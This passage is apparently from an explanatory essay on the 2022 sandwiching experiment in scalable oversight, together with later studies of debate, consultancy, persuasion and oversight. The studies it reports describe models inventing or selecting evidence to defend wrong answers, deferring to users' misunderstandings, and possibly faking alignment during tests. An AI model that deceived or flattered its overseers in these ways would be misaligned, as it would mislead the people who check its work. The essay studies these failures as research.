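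The assisted and unassisted questions were different, so sampling error in both scores affects the measured gain from using the model. Even if the four people's answers always agreed, the individual gain would be 2.8 standard errors on MMLU and 4.3 on QuALITY. The 12-point gain in the MMLU majority vote is about 1.9 standard errors, so it could plausibly be luck. These calculations account only for the choice of questions. Four people per task are too few to show how much the results would vary with different participants, but the low scores of Hendrycks and colleagues' crowdworkers suggest they could vary a lot.

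## Would the result hold for models that mislead or that surpass human experts?

The 2022 result probably wouldn't hold with plain chat if the model were trying to mislead people. In later experiments where advisers had a reason to defend wrong answers, people who heard a single adviser made more mistakes than people who heard two advisers argue against each other. There is much less evidence about models that surpass experts, because nobody can reliably grade their answers on most important tasks. Any part of the gain that came from people knowing things the model didn't would shrink as models improved.

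### Errors without an incentive to mislead

Nothing in the 2022 assistant's training rewarded it for steering someone towards a particular wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues called the model misaligned only in the weak sense that simple prompting failed to bring out all of its abilities.

Adding five sample questions with answers to the prompt raised the model's MMLU score from 57.2% to 61.9%, so this test revealed only about 5 points of misalignment. Bowman and colleagues considered their prompting results relatively weak evidence and relied more on the higher scores of people using the model, which they called "prima facie evidence of some degree of misalignment." But a model that needs careful questioning is very different from one that hides information.

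Training on human preferences does give a model some incentive to be convincing, since people can only reward what looks right to them. One participant found that the model did less "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me" when asked true-or-false questions. The model also accepted corrections, which helped when participants had spotted a mistake, but it sometimes went along with their misunderstandings too.

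Bowman and colleagues reproduce one case in which careful questioning failed. The participant had to say which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The options were laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, and a mix of laissez-faire and democratic. When the participant first asked about the experiment in general, the model described the results of democratic leadership favorably. In a new conversation, the participant asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work. The model replied that it had produced the least, democratic leadership the most, and autocratic leadership "moderate results." In a third conversation, the participant asked the same question about authoritarian leadership, and the model again answered "false." The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

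Participants had recommended this strategy. It works against random mistakes, but here the model rejected the right answer both times. It may have learned a popular belief about leadership instead of the experiment's result. Still, a more suspicious participant might have noticed that the model contradicted itself. It ranked laissez-faire leadership last in the second conversation but called authoritarian leadership the least effective in the third. It also introduced a "participative" style that supposedly did better than the democratic one.

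A model trying to mislead could avoid such contradictions. Erasing the conversation from its memory might not help, because it could work out the same lie again from the same question.

Plain chat also can't draw out knowledge that a model has but doesn't give when asked. Bowman and colleagues list this as a limitation, and suggest that other incentives or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) might bring out more. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that models often don't reveal important facts about their goals and knowledge, and expects this to get worse. Hubinger is more hopeful about interpretability, because a more capable model may be better at pretending to be aligned during a test, but it isn't clear that it would be better at not thinking about the pretense.

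### Advisers who defend wrong answers

Bowman and colleagues saw a way to make sandwiching harder without waiting for a deceptive model. In debate, one side must defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it can, so even a normally helpful model will produce misleading arguments. The same happens in market-making, a related proposal by Hubinger in which a single model looks for the argument that would most change a judge's mind. Bowman later co-authored several experiments of this kind.

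In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they never saw, after either a debate or a consultancy. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the researchers assigned the wrong one half the time. This resembles the 2022 chat, except that the adviser defends the wrong answer on purpose. Judges were right 74% of the time after consultancy and 84% after debate, and the debates were about a third shorter.

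A judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%, so the judges did see through many of the false arguments. People were more skilled than GPT-4 as both debaters and consultants. Judges did better with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters but, more worryingly, worse with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. If this trend continues, a single adviser that may be dishonest will become more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

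In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, again on QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. This is encouraging for debate, but the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, and a supervisor won't always have anything similar to rely on.

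Assigning the wrong answer half the time may be too pessimistic, since most models are right more often than that and would usually defend the answer they would give themselves. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore also tried open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, as setup closer to the 2022 experiment. Wrong answers still convinced judges more often in open consultancy than in debate. The judges were weaker language models, so the study doesn't directly show how people would do. Debate also had a clear advantage over judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed.

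A model can also learn to mislead people without anyone assigning it a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues, including Bowman, trained models with human feedback on QuALITY questions and programming problems, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on programming. On QuALITY, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence for wrong answers.

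This study is the most direct challenge to the 2022 result because it uses one of the same benchmarks and a similar kind of training. But its participants judged a finished answer and couldn't question the model about it, so it is still unclear whether questioning the model would have reversed the effect.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with either a person who earned money for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model was more persuasive than the paid people, both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them. So being able to talk to the model didn't protect people from being misled, although these participants had far less practice than those in the 2022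 experiment and no instructions on cross-examination.

### Can people and aligned models supervise stronger ones?

In late 2025, people disagreed about what the 2022 experiment shows about smarter models, in the comments on Hubinger's post on the forum LessWrong. Hubinger had argued that it is hard for people to oversee a system smarter than they are because they have no ground truth. The system may do things too complex for them to understand, with problems too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger thought that developers had not really faced this problem yet, since people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts.

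The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso was more optimistic. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argued that developers were already getting models to do what they intend. In the comments, Garriga-Alonso compared the next steps to a proof by induction, in which each aligned model helps people align a slightly smarter successor. Garriga-Alonso claimed that the sandwiching experiment had tested this step and "it worked wonderfully," because weak humans with AI help could supervise a stronger misaligned model.

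Bowman and colleagues used a single model as both the helper and the system under supervision. They didn't use a trusted model to help people supervise a stronger one, and they didn't align a successor. On MMLU, the participants also weren't clearly weaker than the model.

Another commenter replied that the gain probably came from the complementary skills of people and models, and that there was no reason to expect it once AI systems were broadly more competent than people. An author of the follow-up study by Recchia and colleagues strongly agreed, citing the study's evidence of deference on MMLU. The author thought people had helped on QuALITY because they were better readers than the language models of 2022. In one conversation, a participant asked the model for the passage that supported its suggested answer, then noticed that the passage supported a different answer.

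This objection is convincing for the comparison with the model alone, but less convincing for supervision in general, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. The participant in the QuALITY example only needed to read well enough to compare one passage with one claim, even if the model was the better reader overall.

Garriga-Alonso answered that the boost is meant for the humans, not the AI, and that the important question is whether people with a strong and mostly aligned helper can supervise an even stronger model. The skeptical commenter accepted part of this and found it more impressive that people with the model beat people without it, since those with the model had drawn out knowledge from it that they lacked.

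But the same commenter asked where the model had learned to give that knowledge. If experts had labelled its training data, or non-experts had done so with access to Google, its expert answers would be no surprise. Expert labelling doesn't seem to explain much, because the human feedback for Anthropic's assistants of that period came from crowdworkers who chose the replies they preferred, not from specialists in the MMLU subjects.

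The commenter's second suggestion is harder to dismiss. The model was trained on a lot of text by experts who answer questions correctly, so the right prompt or further training could get it to imitate them even without expert labels. A superhuman system would have no such text to imitate, because no superhuman experts have written any. This concern applies most clearly to MMLU, where many answers depend on textbook knowledge. On QuALITY, the model mostly had to work from the story it was given, but it still only needed to read as well as a careful person.

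The remaining disagreement is over whether the helpers can keep up. Hubinger thinks the gap between one model and the next will grow. Another commenter replied that this depends on how one measures capability, and that progress is linear by some measures. A chain of models could fail even if the gaps stayed small. If each generation independently had a 95% chance of staying aligned, the chance that all ten of ten generations would stay aligned is about 60%. A sandwiching experiment with a separate helper could test one link in this chain, but not whether errors build up over many generations.

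Garriga-Alonso conceded that a proper test would probably have to wait for superhuman models, or use a weak model and a somewhat stronger one in their place. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review to catch alignment problems. So, at least in late 2025, the company was not yet depending on one model to align the next.

### Sandwiches don't last

Sandwiching tasks become less suitable as models catch up with the experts. MMLU was only loosely suitable in 2022 and is now unsuitable. OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% on it in 2024, above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. On QuALITY, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored about 90% the same year, close to the 93.5% scored by readers without a time limit. Models have improved a great deal since then, so experts would have little to correct in a current model's answers on either task.

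The estimate of selective deference from earlier shows how much this changes the result. Suppose people still know 43% of the MMLU answers and the model gets 92% right, with no link between what each knows. The gain over the model is then

0.43 × (1 − 0.92) = 3.4 points

compared with 18.4 points for the 2022 model with the simplest prompting. Even 3.4 points is probably too high, because people and models tend to know the same answers and some of the remaining "errors" will be mistakes in the answer key.

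Researchers can design new experiments in which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Harder questions may require real experts to check the outcome. Older models keep the old tasks usable, but they are less capable of misleading people. Weaker models can stand in for the non-experts, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues, but they may not make the same mistakes as people.

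Researchers could also test oversight above expert level if a computer can check the answers. For example, they could ask people to judge a model's mathematical arguments, and only then run the arguments through a proof checker. This would supply the ground truth that Hubinger says overseers lack. But nobody needs people to judge an argument that a proof checker can check, so researchers would still have to assume that a method that worked there would also work on questions that no computer can settle.

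### The case for imperfect proxies

That assumption is a weakness of any proxy, but proxies let researchers find out when they were wrong. Without an answer key, for example, Bowman and colleagues couldn't have known that participants were overconfident on MMLU. A shared test also lets researchers compare oversight methods and discard the ones that fail.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) take this approach much further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They note that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten such failures while preserving the model's general abilities. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't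 used. This is good evidence that proxies can speed up progress on measurable problems.

Cases are harder when people don't know what a good answer looks like. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research contains many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks." If AI agents did this research, they could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even without trying to sabotage anything, and developers could then release a misaligned model. Exam questions are a poor stand-in for such work because they have one agreed answer, and a person can usually see why it's right once someone explains it. Even Cotra's example of medical advice is easier in this respect, since people mostly agree on how to judge it.

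Leading researchers at Anthropic have also warned against reading too much into success on easier problems. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike described the field as still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. That is a reason to treat success and failure on proxies differently. If people can't catch a model's confident mistakes on an exam question, there is little reason to trust the same method with a safety assessment, but catching them shows only that the method works on the easier problem.
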